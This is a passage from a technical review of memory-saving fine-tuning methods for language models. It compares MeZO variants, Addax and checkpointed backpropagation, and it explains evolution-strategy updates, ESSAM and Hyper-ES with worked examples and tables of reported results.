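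On LLaMA-7B, Sparse MeZO averaged 80.3% over six tasks, compared with 76.6% for MeZO. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 70% accuracy in about 5,000 steps, while MeZO took 17,500. Both methods use two passes per step, so Sparse MeZO also needed fewer passes. It also did better than MeZO on RTE with LLaMA-30B, at 82.1% compared with 76.9%. With Mistral-7B, it scored 26.6% on algebra word problems, compared with 24.0% for MeZO, but both scores are not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers.

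A random mask averaged only 76.9%, so perturbing fewer weights is not enough. In the calculation for averaged directions, progress depends on ‖∇L‖²/d, the average squared gradient per weight, and a random subset leaves that average about the same. Masking to the small weights therefore helps only if they have larger gradients on average, or lower curvature. LOZO and SubZero instead restrict the perturbation to be low-rank.

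### Backpropagating through the short texts

Addax, from Li and colleagues, uses backpropagation where there is room for it. Because longer texts need more memory for activations, Addax divides the training set at a chosen length. Each step runs MeZO's two forward passes on a batch of long texts and in-place SGD on a batch of short ones. With a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,[\,\lambda\cdot\text{slope}\cdot z+(1-\lambda)\,\nabla L_{\text{short}}\,]$$

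It adds no stored copies of the weights, only the activations of the short texts. On OPT-30B with a single 80 GB GPU, Li and colleagues report these averages for datasets with texts of up to 260 tokens and for datasets with longer ones:

| Method | Short texts: score | Short texts: minutes | Long texts: score | Long texts: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO | 69.3 | 656 | 68.7 | 776 |
| In-place SGD | 75.1 | 3 | out of memory | – |
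| Addax | 78.7 | 14.5 | 82.0 | 28.5 |

The minutes are the time taken to reach the best validation score. On long texts with Llama-2-70B, Addax scored 88.9 with a peak memory of 218 GB, while MeZO scored 73.3 with 186 GB.

Nearly all of the speedup comes from backpropagation, as the in-place SGD row shows. Li and colleagues suggest that the zeroth-order part also improves accuracy by smoothing the loss. In their theory, however, the best λ is roughly one over the number of weights, which is almost zero. Addax also had more settings to tune than in-place SGD, which could explain some of its 3.6-point lead on short texts.

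Addax works only if the short texts are representative enough to teach the task. Unlike MeZO, it needs a differentiable loss for the short texts, and seeds and slopes alone are not enough to rebuild the trained model.

### What survives an equal budget

Steps are a poor unit of comparison because optimizers use very different numbers of forward evaluations per step. *SubZero+* (2026) gives every method 40,000 forward evaluations and tunes each method's step size on every benchmark. MeZO uses them in 20,000 steps of two evaluations, and SubZero+ in 400 steps of 100. Counting steps would make SubZero+ appear to need a fiftieth of MeZO's evaluations, when both use the same number. *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling* (2026) also fixes the total number of passes. *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives every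 optimizer six passes, but chose six because it suited the paper's own method. All three papers promote a new optimizer.

With equal numbers of forward passes, MeZO-SVRG still outperforms MeZO, but only when MeZO is run without a prompt. Sparse MeZO and AdaMeZO use two passes per step, as MeZO does, so a comparison at equal steps is also one at equal passes. HiZOO's 0.3-point lead on OPT-1.3B would probably disappear, because each of its steps takes 50% more passes. For Addax, time and memory are better measures than forward passes.

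Tuning MeZO well can matter more than any of these gains. On LLaMA-7B, Liu and colleagues report an average of 76.6% for plain MeZO over six tasks. On the same tasks, the results of Cai and colleagues average 68.2% for MeZO and 71.3% for AdaMeZO, so their improved method scores about five points below Liu and colleagues' baseline. The step size is a likely cause. Cai and colleagues list 10⁻⁷ for OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3B, while Liu and colleagues found 10⁻⁶ stable on RTE. Cai and colleagues also stopped a run when its validation loss had not improved for 500 steps, which is early for a method this noisy.

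Comparing results within a single paper avoids this problem, and Liu and colleagues' comparison on LLaMA2-7B covers the most variants. Over four tasks, plain MeZO averaged 76.3%, the Adam version 77.1%, and ZO-AdaMU, another adaptive method, 77.8%. AdaZeta, which perturbs small added components, averaged 77.9%. Plain MeZO on a LoRA adapter averaged 78.5%, and Sparse MeZO 80.0%. Liu and colleagues designed Sparse MeZO, so an independent replication would be more useful than another variant.

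Such repeats take a lot of compute. In *GRZO* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3-8B or OPT-13B on one task takes 4 to 8 hours on a server with eight GPUs. This may be why papers from 2026 still test on OPT models from 2022 and Llama 3 models from 2024. Whether the ranking holds on newer models is unknown.

The table gives added memory relative to MeZO.

| Method | Added memory | Cost per step | Reported gain over MeZO | Models tested |
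|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO-SVRG | two copies of the weights | 4 passes, plus 2 over the training set at each refresh | 1 to 28 points, without prompts | DistilBERT to OPT-6.7B |
| HiZOO | one copy of the weights | 3 passes | 0.3 points on OPT-1.3B | OPT-1.3B to 30B, LLaMA-3B and 7B |
| AdaMeZO | about 7% | 2 passes, plus regenerating ten directions | 1.2 to 4.2 points on average | RoBERTa-large, OPT-1.3B to 30B, LLaMA-3B and 7B |
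| MEAZO | one number | 2 passes | less sensitive to step size | Llama-3.2 1B and others |
| Sparse MeZO | none | 2 passes, plus computing the mask | 3.7 points on average | LLaMA-7B and 30B, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B |
| Addax | activations of short texts | 2 passes on long texts, plus backpropagation on short ones | 14 points and 15 times faster on OPT-13B | RoBERTa-large to Llama-2-70B |

Whatever the method, the first steps are to choose a prompt that suits the task and to try several step sizes for plain MeZO. Backpropagation is the right choice if it fits in memory for all the texts, and Addax is if it fits only for the shorter ones. If it does not fit at all, or the score has no gradient, Sparse MeZO is the first variant to try because it has the largest gain among those that add no memory. MEAZO adds little overhead and is useful when there is no time to tune the step size.

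HiZOO and MeZO-SVRG are hard to justify, because they use more memory than MeZO, and the extra may be enough to train a LoRA adapter with backpropagation. Liu and colleagues measured LoRA on LLaMA-7B with one example per batch and found an average memory use of 22.4 GB and an average accuracy of 82.3%. LoRA used 1.5 times as much memory as MeZO, and HiZOO uses about 1.5 times as much too.

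## How much accuracy and time supervised tasks lose without backpropagation

MeZO nearly matches backpropagation at judging whether a review is positive, but it often scores 10 or more points lower on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its runs also usually take longer because it needs so many more steps, even though each step is faster. Since 2025 the main dispute has been whether MeZO still saves enough memory, compared with backpropagation that uses checkpointing, to justify the lost accuracy and time.

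### MeZO against Adam in 2023

Malladi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large for 100,000 steps with MeZO and 1,000 with Adam. With 512 examples per class, MeZO's accuracy was 0.6 points lower than Adam's on SST-2 and 3 points lower on TREC. The gap was wider on SNLI, where MeZO scored 83.0% and Adam 88.7%.

They then trained OPT-13B on 1,000 examples from each of 11 tasks, for 20,000 steps with MeZO and 625 with Adam. They also tested in-context learning and linear probing, which take less compute. In-context learning puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Linear probing freezes the model and trains a simple classifier on its internal representation of the text. Averaged over the 11 tasks, the model without fine-tuning scored 53.3, linear probing 52.1, in-context learning 62.8, MeZO 69.4 and Adam 72.5. Linear probing had the highest score on SST-2, at 93.4%, but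 its F1 score on SQuAD was only 3.7, because SQuAD requires the model to write out an answer. MeZO did about as well with a LoRA adapter (69.4) or a prefix (70.0) as with the full weights.

Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO beat Adam or came within one point of it on 7 of the 11 tasks. This count takes the best of the three MeZO versions on each task, and with the full-weights version alone it is 6. The 7 tasks include two multiple-choice tasks, COPA and ReCoRD, on which Adam made the model worse. MeZO won on ReCoRD mainly because it changed the score very little, from 81.2 to 81.7, while Adam lowered it to 74.1.

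The main comparison on OPT-13B leaves out LoRA trained with backpropagation, which a user short of memory would probably try first. On LLaMA-7B, Liu and colleagues found that this method scored 5.7 points higher than MeZO.

### Which tasks lose the most

The gaps are larger on RoBERTa-large with only 16 examples per class. Cai and colleagues report these accuracies. The last column shows MeZO's improvement over the untrained model as a share of the improvement from backpropagation.

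| Task | Type | Untrained | MeZO | Backpropagation | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment | 79.0 | 90.6 | 91.8 | 91% |
| SST-5 | sentiment, five grades | 35.5 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 72% |
| RTE | inference | 51.4 | 61.6 | 66.4 | 68% |
| MNLI | inference | 48.8 | 58.1 | 70.0 | 44% |
| SNLI | inference | 50.2 | 67.3 | 77.5 | 63% |
| TREC | topic | 32.0 | 67.3 | 85.0 | 67% |

The accuracy gap between MeZO and backpropagation tends to be larger on tasks where fine-tuning helps more. On SST-2, backpropagation improves accuracy by 13 points over the model before fine-tuning, and MeZO ends 1 point behind. On TREC, backpropagation improves it by 53 points, and MeZO ends 18 behind. MeZO achieves about the same share of backpropagation's gain on TREC as on RTE, so it isn't unusually bad at sorting questions by topic. With 512 examples per class and 100,000 steps, its gap on TREC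 was only 3 points.

Larger models show a different pattern. The next table averages results across tasks of the same type, using data from Malladi and colleagues for OPT-13B and from Cai and colleagues for LLaMA-7B. "BP" means backpropagation with Adam or a similar optimizer.

| Type and tasks | OPT-13B untrained | OPT-13B MeZO | OPT-13B BP | LLaMA-7B untrained | LLaMA-7B MeZO | LLaMA-7B BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
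| Sentiment (SST-2) | 59 | 91 | 92 | 60 | 86 | 95 |
| Inference (RTE, CB) | 53 | 67 | 77 | 49 | 57 | 90 |
| Questions about a passage (BoolQ, MultiRC) | 53 | 64 | 74 | 58 | 65 | 81 |
| Word senses and pronouns (WiC, WSC) | 47 | 62 | 67 | 54 | 58 | 60 |
| Multiple choice (COPA, ReCoRD) | 81 | 85 | 77 | 82 | 80 | 78 |
| Written answers (SQuAD, DROP) | 30 | 58 | 58 | 38 | 51 | 64 |

The LLaMA-7B columns probably exaggerate the gap, because Liu and colleagues got much better results from plain MeZO on the same model. Still, the gap is wide on both models for inference tasks and questions about a passage, while neither method gains much on multiple choice.

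In-context learning scores offer a better clue than untrained scores to how close MeZO comes to Adam on OPT-13B. The amount left to learn from the untrained score can't explain the results, because SST-2 starts at 59% and MeZO still nearly matches Adam's 92%. Solved examples in the prompt raise OPT-13B to 87.0% on SST-2 and to an F1 score of 75.9 on SQuAD without changing a weight, so the model could already do most of both tasks and only had to learn what was being asked. On CB, an inference task, solved examples bring it to just 57.1%, while MeZO reaches 67.9% and Adam 83.9%. Results are similar on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In-context learning scores 50.5% there (guessing gives 50%), MeZO 61.1% and Adam 70.1%.

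MeZO therefore seems better at bringing out an ability the model already has than at teaching it a new one. Its failure without a suitable prompt also suggests this. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing scores, not from measuring how far the weights had to move. WSC also doesn't fit the pattern. In-context learning scored 39.4% on it, while linear probing, MeZO and Adam all scored 63.5%, which suggests that all three models gave the more common answer every time.

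There is less evidence that MeZO does worse when answers are longer, and the kind of reasoning a task requires appears to matter more. Answers in SQuAD and DROP are only a few words long, while GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, calls for longer written solutions. In *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Backpropagation raised accuracy from 27.3% to 54.3%, while a basic zeroth-order method raised it to only 36.3%, a third of the gain. On BoolQ, where the answer is yes or no, the same method achieved only 15% of backpropagation's gain.

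### From steps to hours

On OPT-13B, MeZO's 20,000 steps take 40,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so Adam's 625 steps are equivalent to about 1,900 forward passes. By this count, MeZO needs about 21 times as much computation, before allowing for any difference in batch size.

Theory roughly explains why MeZO doesn't need billions of times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. Under Malladi and colleagues' assumptions, it needs on the order of r + 1 times as many, where r is the effective rank of the curvature, or the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. The earlier loss θ₁² + 3θ₂² has curvatures of 2 and 6, so r is 8/6, or about 1.3. If only a few directions curve strongly, r stays small even in a model with billions of weights. But Malladi and colleagues considered r too expensive to measure on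 a large language model, so the theory can't predict how many steps a given task will take.

The length of a run also depends on the time per step. On a model with 30 billion weights, Malladi and colleagues measured MeZO's steps as 7.74 times faster than Adam's. If a MeZO step takes 1 second and the runs need as many steps as on OPT-13B, Adam's 625 steps take 625 × 7.74 = 4,838 seconds, or 81 minutes. MeZO's 20,000 steps take 20,000 seconds, or 5.6 hours, which is four times as long. But MeZO needs only one GPU and Adam needs eight, so MeZO uses 5.6 GPU-hours and Adam 10.8. This fits Malladi and colleagues' report that MeZO used half as many GPU-hours. They warn that the saving depends heavily on the implementation.

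On a small model, even a single MeZO step can be slower than a step with backpropagation. Cai and colleagues timed OPT-1.3B on SST-2 with one example per batch and measured 0.21 seconds per step for MeZO and 0.12 for Adam, probably because adding and removing noise takes much of the time when the batch is tiny. At those speeds, 20,000 MeZO steps take 70 minutes and 625 Adam steps take 75 seconds. The difference was even larger in Li and colleagues' runs on OPT-30B with short texts, where in-place SGD took minutes and MeZO took hours.

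### The checkpointing objection

Panchal and colleagues argue in *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation* (2025; revised version at ICML 2026) that backpropagation usually fits in memory. If it did not, MeZO's longer training time and lower accuracy might be acceptable. They object that earlier papers compared zeroth-order methods with backpropagation that stores every activation, although checkpointing is widely available and stores far fewer.

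Panchal and colleagues compared 16 ways of computing or estimating gradients on five text tasks and two image question-answering tasks, using three random seeds. They compressed the models' frozen weights to 4 bits and trained LoRA adapters of rank one, the smallest possible. For Llama 3.1 8B on AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory on a 48 GB GPU. Checkpointed backpropagation needed 11.66 GB and the basic zeroth-order method 5.99 GB. On OPT-13B, the figures were 14.41 GB and 8.95 GB. Panchal and colleagues call the two methods' memory use comparable, which understates a ratio of 1.6 to 1.9, but the difference was only about 5.5 GB on either model.

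Backpropagation reached 94.2% on AGNews, 88.3% on BoolQ and 85.2% on MultiRC. MeZO with prompts reached 80.5%, 58.2% and 60.4%. Backpropagation also needed less computation overall, even though its steps cost more:

| Llama 3.1 8B on AGNews | Checkpointed backpropagation | Basic zeroth-order method |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per step | 434 | 289 |
| Steps until accuracy leveled off | 1,500 | 8,700 |
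| Total, in millions of trillions | 0.65 | 2.51 |
| Final accuracy | 94.2% | 73.6% |

The zeroth-order step takes a third less computation than the checkpointed backpropagation step, because it uses two forward passes and the checkpointed step uses the equivalent of about three. Those three are the forward pass, its recomputation, and a backward pass that takes only about as much computation as a forward pass because nearly all the weights are frozen. The zeroth-order run would have had to finish within about 2,260 steps to match backpropagation's total computation, but it took almost four times as many. Averaging ten directions per step raised its accuracy to 86.7% but brought its total computation to 37 times that of backpropagation.

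The zeroth-order runs in this comparison look weak, however. Only the MeZO runs used a prompt to turn classification into next-word prediction, although the importance of prompts was clear from 2023. Even with prompts, MeZO reached only 58.2% on BoolQ with a model of 8 billion weights. In *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*, it reached 82.0% with Qwen3-4B, a model half the size. The models and training setups differ, so this doesn't prove that Panchal and colleagues tuned MeZO badly, but their 30-point gap on BoolQ is probably near the upper end of what a careful user would see.

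The on-device paper also comes closest to answering the objection, which it cites. It compares the models a user can train in a fixed amount of memory, rather than how well each method works on a fixed model. On BoolQ, MeZO used 12.45 GB to train Qwen3-4B to 82.0%, while backpropagation used 24.01 GB to train Qwen3-0.6B to 78.2%. On MultiRC, MeZO again trained the larger model in about half the memory and scored 84.5% to backpropagation's 80.7%.

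The paper doesn't mention using checkpointing for these measurements, so they don't resolve the checkpointing objection. The weights of a 0.6-billion-weight model take up only 1.2 GB at 16 bits each, so most of the 24 GB was probably activations, which checkpointing would reduce. Panchal and colleagues used checkpointed backpropagation to train an 8-billion-weight model in less memory than MeZO used for Qwen3-4B, although their 4-bit weights and small adapters also reduced memory use, and the texts were different.

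The on-device paper estimates the effect of checkpointing by formula. Without checkpointing, backpropagation on a model shaped like Llama 2 7B needs up to 25 times as much memory as MeZO when the text is 32,768 tokens long. Checkpointing reduces that factor to about 5. At moderate lengths the factor is about 2, mainly because backpropagation stores a full gradient alongside the weights. Training a LoRA adapter or using in-place SGD removes most of that extra memory, so MeZO's clearest remaining memory advantage is on very long texts.

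*ZOIF* (2026) also reports a small memory gap on a different task, choosing training data. It introduces a forward-only method and tests it on Llama-3.2-1B against a version that uses gradients. The forward-only method used 2.96 GB. Checkpointing and moving activations off the GPU cut the gradient version's memory from 3.91 GB to 3.18 GB but nearly tripled its running time.

### Matching backpropagation with many more passes

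*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that zeroth-order methods can match backpropagation's accuracy. It replaces MeZO's thousands of small steps with fewer than 300 large ones, each averaging many directions over a large batch. Its optimizer, 1.5-SPSA, also runs one unperturbed pass per step to estimate the curvature along each direction, and gives less weight to directions with high curvature.

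On OPT-13B, 1.5-SPSA scored 94.5% on SST-2 and 77.7% on RTE, compared with 92.0% and 70.8% for Adam. It was within a point of Adam on BoolQ but scored 61.9% on WiC, compared with Adam's 70.1%. The Adam scores come from Malladi and colleagues' 2023 paper, so a better-tuned baseline might do better. Chaubard and colleagues ran their own Adam baseline for Qwen3-1.7B on a tool-use task, trying six step sizes for each method. The best accuracy was 79.0% for 1.5-SPSA and 77.0% for Adam.

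With a fixed budget of 500,000 forward passes on SST-2, larger batches and more directions per step improved accuracy up to a point. This contradicts the earlier calculation that averaging directions gains nothing per pass, perhaps because that calculation leaves out noise from the batch. But the comparison with MeZO doesn't use the same number of passes for both methods. Chaubard and colleagues report that MeZO took 100,000 steps (200,000 passes) on OPT-13B, whereas Malladi and colleagues ran 20,000 steps (40,000 passes) on the OPT models. The 1.5-SPSA run on SST-2 took 70 steps and 179,000 passes, more than four times MeZO's 40,000.

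The run without backpropagation also took nearly 100 times as many passes as Adam's run, which was equivalent to about 1,900, and each pass covered 16 examples instead of Adam's 8. Many GPUs can share the passes within a step, so the run need not take 100 times as long, but someone with that many GPUs has less reason to avoid backpropagation. Chaubard and colleagues acknowledge that checkpointing could considerably reduce backpropagation's memory use, but they did not include it in their comparison.

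## Running an evolution strategy on a reward

When the reward is for a whole answer, policy-gradient methods have to estimate an update direction from samples, just as ES does, so backpropagation loses the advantage it has on supervised tasks. Qiu and colleagues use a very simple form of ES with such rewards.

### One iteration

Each iteration starts with N new noise seeds, one for each member of the population. To build a member, the program adds σ times its seed's noise to the weights in place, layer by layer. The member answers the training questions with greedy decoding and receives one score, R. The program then regenerates the same noise and subtracts it, which restores θ for the next member. In the pseudocode below, `add_noise` is the routine from the MeZO step.

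```
for each iteration:
    draw N noise seeds s[1] ... s[N]
    for n = 1 to N:                       # in any order, on any machine
        add_noise(θ, +σ, s[n])
        R[n] = reward of θ on the training questions
        add_noise(θ, −σ, s[n])            # back at θ
    for n = 1 to N:
        Z[n] = (R[n] − mean(R)) / std(R)
    for n = 1 to N:
        add_noise(θ, α · Z[n] / N, s[n])  # the update
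```

The last loop carries out the update

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}Z_n z_n$$

Here the lowercase zₙ is a direction vector with one entry per model parameter, and the capital Zₙ is the member's z-score, the number of standard deviations the member's score lies above or below the population mean.

### An update with four members

If four members score 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4. The squared differences from the mean are 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025, so the standard deviation is 0.158. The table shows the update for a single model weight, using made-up noise.

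| Member | Score | Score minus mean | Z | Noise z for this weight | Z × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.26 | 0.9 | −1.14 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.63 | −1.1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.3 | 0.38 |

The products add up to 0.19. Dividing by 4 and multiplying by a step size of 0.0005 gives a weight increase of 0.00002. Member 3 contributes to the increase even though it scored badly, because its noise lowered the weight and the update moves in the opposite direction.

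Subtracting the mean matters a great deal in a small population. If the raw scores were the multipliers, the sum would be 0.23. Of that, 0.20 would be the average score of 0.4 times the sum of the four noise values, which happens to be 0.5. That part does not depend on which members did better. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.03, and dividing by 0.158 gives the 0.19 above. Subtracting the mean also shrinks the estimate to (N−1)/N of its size on average, because each member's own score is part of the mean. A leave-one-out baseline, which averages only the other members' scores, avoids this.

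Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the update independent of the reward's scale. Sun, Dang and colleagues show in *ESSAM* (2026) that if the reward is smooth over distances of about σ, the standard deviation of the scores is roughly σ times the length of the gradient. The division then cancels the gradient's length, so the update is on average a step of length α along the gradient. This may help explain why Qiu and colleagues could use one step size for seven models. However, a population whose scores barely differ still produces a full-sized update, based mostly on noise. Sun and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores are equal.

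### What the seven implementation choices are for

Qiu and colleagues list seven implementation choices, and their ICML slides present four of them as savings of memory or computation. The largest saving comes from storing seeds instead of noise. Thirty directions for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would take 420 GB, while thirty seeds take a few hundred bytes. Perturbing and restoring the layers in place avoids a second copy of the model, as in MeZO. The update also works one layer and one seed at a time, because storing the summed direction would take as much memory as the model. Finally, the population members don't depend on one another, so different GPUs can evaluate them in parallel.

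The z-scores, greedy decoding and the treatment of σ affect the update itself. Greedy decoding keeps sampling noise out of the scores. If a model had an even chance on each of 200 questions, random sampling alone would give its accuracy a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. With greedy decoding, training improves the model's greedy answers, which may differ from those a user gets when sampling.

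The standard ES formula divides the sum by both N and σ. Qiu and colleagues absorb 1/σ into the step size α, which saves one operation. Their α of 0.0005 with σ = 0.001 therefore corresponds to 0.0000005 in the standard formula. Copying their α into a program that still divides by σ makes the steps a thousand times too large.

The experiment code also departs from the formula by resetting the random generator to the member's seed at every layer instead of once per member, which the pseudocode does not show. Layers of the same shape therefore receive identical noise and identical updates, and the search covers far fewer independent dimensions than the model has weights. Qiu and colleagues call the noise partially correlated and report that fully independent noise made no significant difference in preliminary experiments.

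Adding the members' contributions one at a time can run into the same rounding problem as MeZO's updates. With N = 30 and α = 0.0005, one member typically changes a weight by less than 0.00002, and for a bf16 weight near 0.02, about 99 in 100 of these additions would be lost to rounding. The sum over all members is typically about 0.00009, which is often large enough to change the weight. A program that uses bf16 should therefore sum the contributions in 32-bit numbers, one layer at a time, before changing that layer's weights.

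### The published settings

Most of the experiments use Countdown, a puzzle that gives the model several numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, the model can answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. In a worked example from Qiu and colleagues, a correct answer in the required format earns a reward of 1.1, including 0.1 for the format. The format reward probably helps weak models at the start. Even if no member of the population solves any puzzle, the members can still differ in how often they follow the format, and the update can use the resulting differences in reward.

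The Countdown runs used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for 500 iterations on 200 training questions, with 2,000 other questions for testing. If every member answers every question, an iteration takes 30 × 200 = 6,000 answers and a run takes 3 million. The evidence for this assumption is that Sun and colleagues describe using all 200 examples at once instead of the usual small batches, and Qiu and colleagues state that the batch was the entire training set in a similar experiment on small Sudoku puzzles. All figures in the last column below rely on the same assumption.

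| Task | N | σ | α | Iterations | Training examples | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 30 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 500 | 200 | 3 million |
| Short answers | 30 | 0.0005 to 0.0015 | σ/2 | 1,000 | 2 | 60,000 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 32 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2,500 | 800 | 64 million |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 50 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 1,500 | 200 | 15 million |

The number of answers varies a thousandfold between tasks, but σ and α hardly change. In three of the four rows, α is half of σ. With that ratio and 30 members, a typical weight moves by α/√30 per update, or about 9% of the perturbation size σ. This calculation doesn't explain why so few members are enough for billions of weights.

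Training on one small, fixed set reduces randomness within a run because every iteration uses the same questions, though Sun and colleagues object that it adds randomness and is not standard practice. The greater risk is that the result depends on which 200 questions the researchers picked. Drawing small batches from a larger training set reduces that risk, as long as all members in an iteration answer the same batch. Otherwise, a member could score well because it drew easier questions.

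These answers also take more compute than MeZO's evaluations. MeZO evaluates a given text in one forward pass, while each member of an ES population has to generate its answer, which takes one pass per token. Sun and colleagues speed this up with vLLM, a program for fast inference that stores intermediate results for the tokens already generated. These results use more memory when answers are longer or when more are generated at once, so "the memory of inference" depends on how fast one wants the run to go.

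### What Qiu and colleagues left out of the 2017 recipe

Salimans and colleagues used several additions that Qiu and colleagues dropped to keep the algorithm simple.

Rank shaping replaces each score with its rank in the population. Suppose the fourth member in the example scored 6.0 instead of 0.6. The mean would rise to 1.75, and the z-score of the member with 0.5 would fall from 0.63 to −0.51, so the update would move away from the second-best perturbation. The ranks would stay the same, so a rank-shaped update would not change. But when rewards lie between 0 and 1.1, no single score can distort the mean this much.

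Mirrored sampling evaluates antithetic pairs, which cancels the error from curvature but covers only 15 directions with 30 evaluations. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every update, which keeps them from growing so large that noise of size σ no longer affects them. This is sensible for a network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning it would also pull the model away from its pretrained weights, so decay toward those weights would make more sense. The 2017 recipe also included virtual batch normalization, which standardizes a network's internal values against a fixed set of examples.

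Qiu and colleagues also left out Adam, and Dbouk and colleagues' objection to zeroth-order Adam applies here too. Averaging over 30 population members reduces the part of the squared gradient estimate that all weights share. But in a model with a billion weights, that part is still about 30 million times the average squared gradient of one weight, so Adam has little basis for scaling the weights' updates differently.

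Qiu and colleagues suggest that restoring these additions could improve their results. Two later methods offer little evidence on this. ESSAM, from Sun and colleagues, keeps the z-scores and the unpaired noise. Hyper-ES weights its members by rank, but it searches over about a thousand numbers instead of the full model, and its ablations don't isolate the effect of ranking.

### Spreading the work over many machines

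Each worker holds a complete copy of the model, receives some of the seeds, and returns a score for each seed. In the published pseudocode, one main process then computes the update and sends the new weights to the others. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, it sends 14 GB to each worker after every iteration.

The workers can avoid that transfer by computing the update themselves, because the seeds and scores completely determine the update. Thirty seeds and thirty scores, at 4 bytes each, come to 240 bytes. Ordinary distributed training must combine gradients as large as the trained weights at every step, which requires fast connections between GPUs. An ES population can run on machines with slow connections, and Qiu and colleagues suggest spreading it over several data centers.

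This reduces network traffic but gives each worker more computation. Every worker has to regenerate all 30 directions to compute the update, however few members it evaluated. With 30 workers, each one generates noise twice for its own member, once to perturb and once to restore, and then 30 more times for the update. Adding machines shortens the evaluation phase but not the time each worker spends regenerating noise for the update. The evaluation phase lasts until the slowest worker finishes, which may be the one whose member writes the longest answers.

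Rounding can also make the copies diverge, because 16-bit weights do not return exactly to their starting values after each perturbation, and each worker uses different seeds. After many iterations, the workers would be perturbing slightly different models when they should all be perturbing the same one. Periodically sending out the full weights corrects this, as does keeping an untouched copy on each worker, though the extra copy doubles memory use.

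### ESSAM: measuring the update from a worse point

Sun and colleagues argue that plain ES tends to end on sharp peaks, where the reward is high but falls quickly when the weights change, and that such models generalize poorly. Their remedy comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a technique for ordinary training. ESSAM scores one population around θ and uses it to take a step in the wrong direction. It scores a second population, with new noise, around the point it reaches, and then returns to θ and applies the update measured there:

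$$\theta_{\text{probe}}=\theta-\frac{\rho}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}Z_n z_n,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}Z'_n z'_n$$

The primes mark the second population, and ρ sets the length of the backward step. ESSAM tries to improve the reward at a nearby point where it is low, which should favor regions where the reward stays high throughout. It needs no extra memory, because it can rebuild both sums from seeds, but each update takes twice as many evaluations.

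The size of the backward step raises doubts about this explanation. An equation in the paper also divides the step by σ. At the published settings, this would move a typical weight by 0.006 to 0.01, up to half the size of a weight near 0.02, and probably ruin the model. The pseudocode omits the division, as does the version described above. With ρ = 0.0001 and α = 0.00025, the backward step is then 0.4 times as long as an ordinary update and changes each weight by about a hundredth of σ. Plain ES already averages the reward over perturbations about a hundred times larger, so it is unclear why the second population should give a much better update direction.

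The results of ESSAM-F, a faster variant, are even harder to explain. It uses 5 or 10 members for the backward step and 40 or 60 for the update, which nearly halves the evaluations. It also scales the backward step so that its length over the whole model is exactly ρ. At the listed ρ of 0.0001, this step would change each weight in a model with 500 million weights by about 0.000000005, which 16-bit rounding would erase. Yet ESSAM-F averaged 78.0% on GSM8K over seven models, compared with 78.3% for ESSAM and 76.0% for plain ES. Either Sun and colleagues used a different ρ from the one they list, or something other than the backward step explains the improvement over plain ES.

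### Hyper-ES: searching over mixtures of gradient updates

*HYPER-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces random directions through the full model with ten learned ones. It first runs GRPO ten times with LoRA adapters, for only seven steps each, on problems grouped by the number of reasoning steps they require. The change each run makes to the weights is one direction, and ES then searches for the best way to combine the ten.

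For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the program divides the model's weights into 48 groups and gives each of the 10 directions a drop rate and a mixing weight in each group, which makes 48 × 10 × 2 = 960 numbers to optimize. To turn these numbers into a model, the program randomly sets some of each direction's entries to zero, in the proportion given by the drop rate. The remaining entries for a given weight may differ in sign, so the program adds them up using the mixing weights, takes the sign of the sum, and averages only the entries with that sign. For example, changes of 0.002, 0.001 and −0.001 with mixing weights of 1, 1 and 2 have a weighted sum of 0.001. This is positive, so the merged change is the average of 0.002 and 0.001, or 0.0015. A global factor then scales the result.

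The optimizer is CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns the shape of its noise. In each generation it draws 24 sets of the 960 numbers, builds a model from each set, and ranks the models by accuracy on 600 validation problems. The next center of the search is an average of the best 12 sets, weighted toward the higher ranks. CMA-ES also updates the size of its noise and a covariance matrix, which records which numbers tend to improve together. With 960 numbers, that matrix has about 920,000 entries. With a billion weights it would have a billion billion, which is why full-parameter ES draws the noise for each weight independently from the same distribution.

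Gu and colleagues justify the change by arguing that random perturbations of a large model are almost at right angles to the gradient, so ES drifts without making progress. But the score-weighted sum of these perturbations still points uphill on average. Their experiments also don't test the algorithm of Qiu and colleagues, since the ES baseline is CMA-ES applied to LoRA weights.

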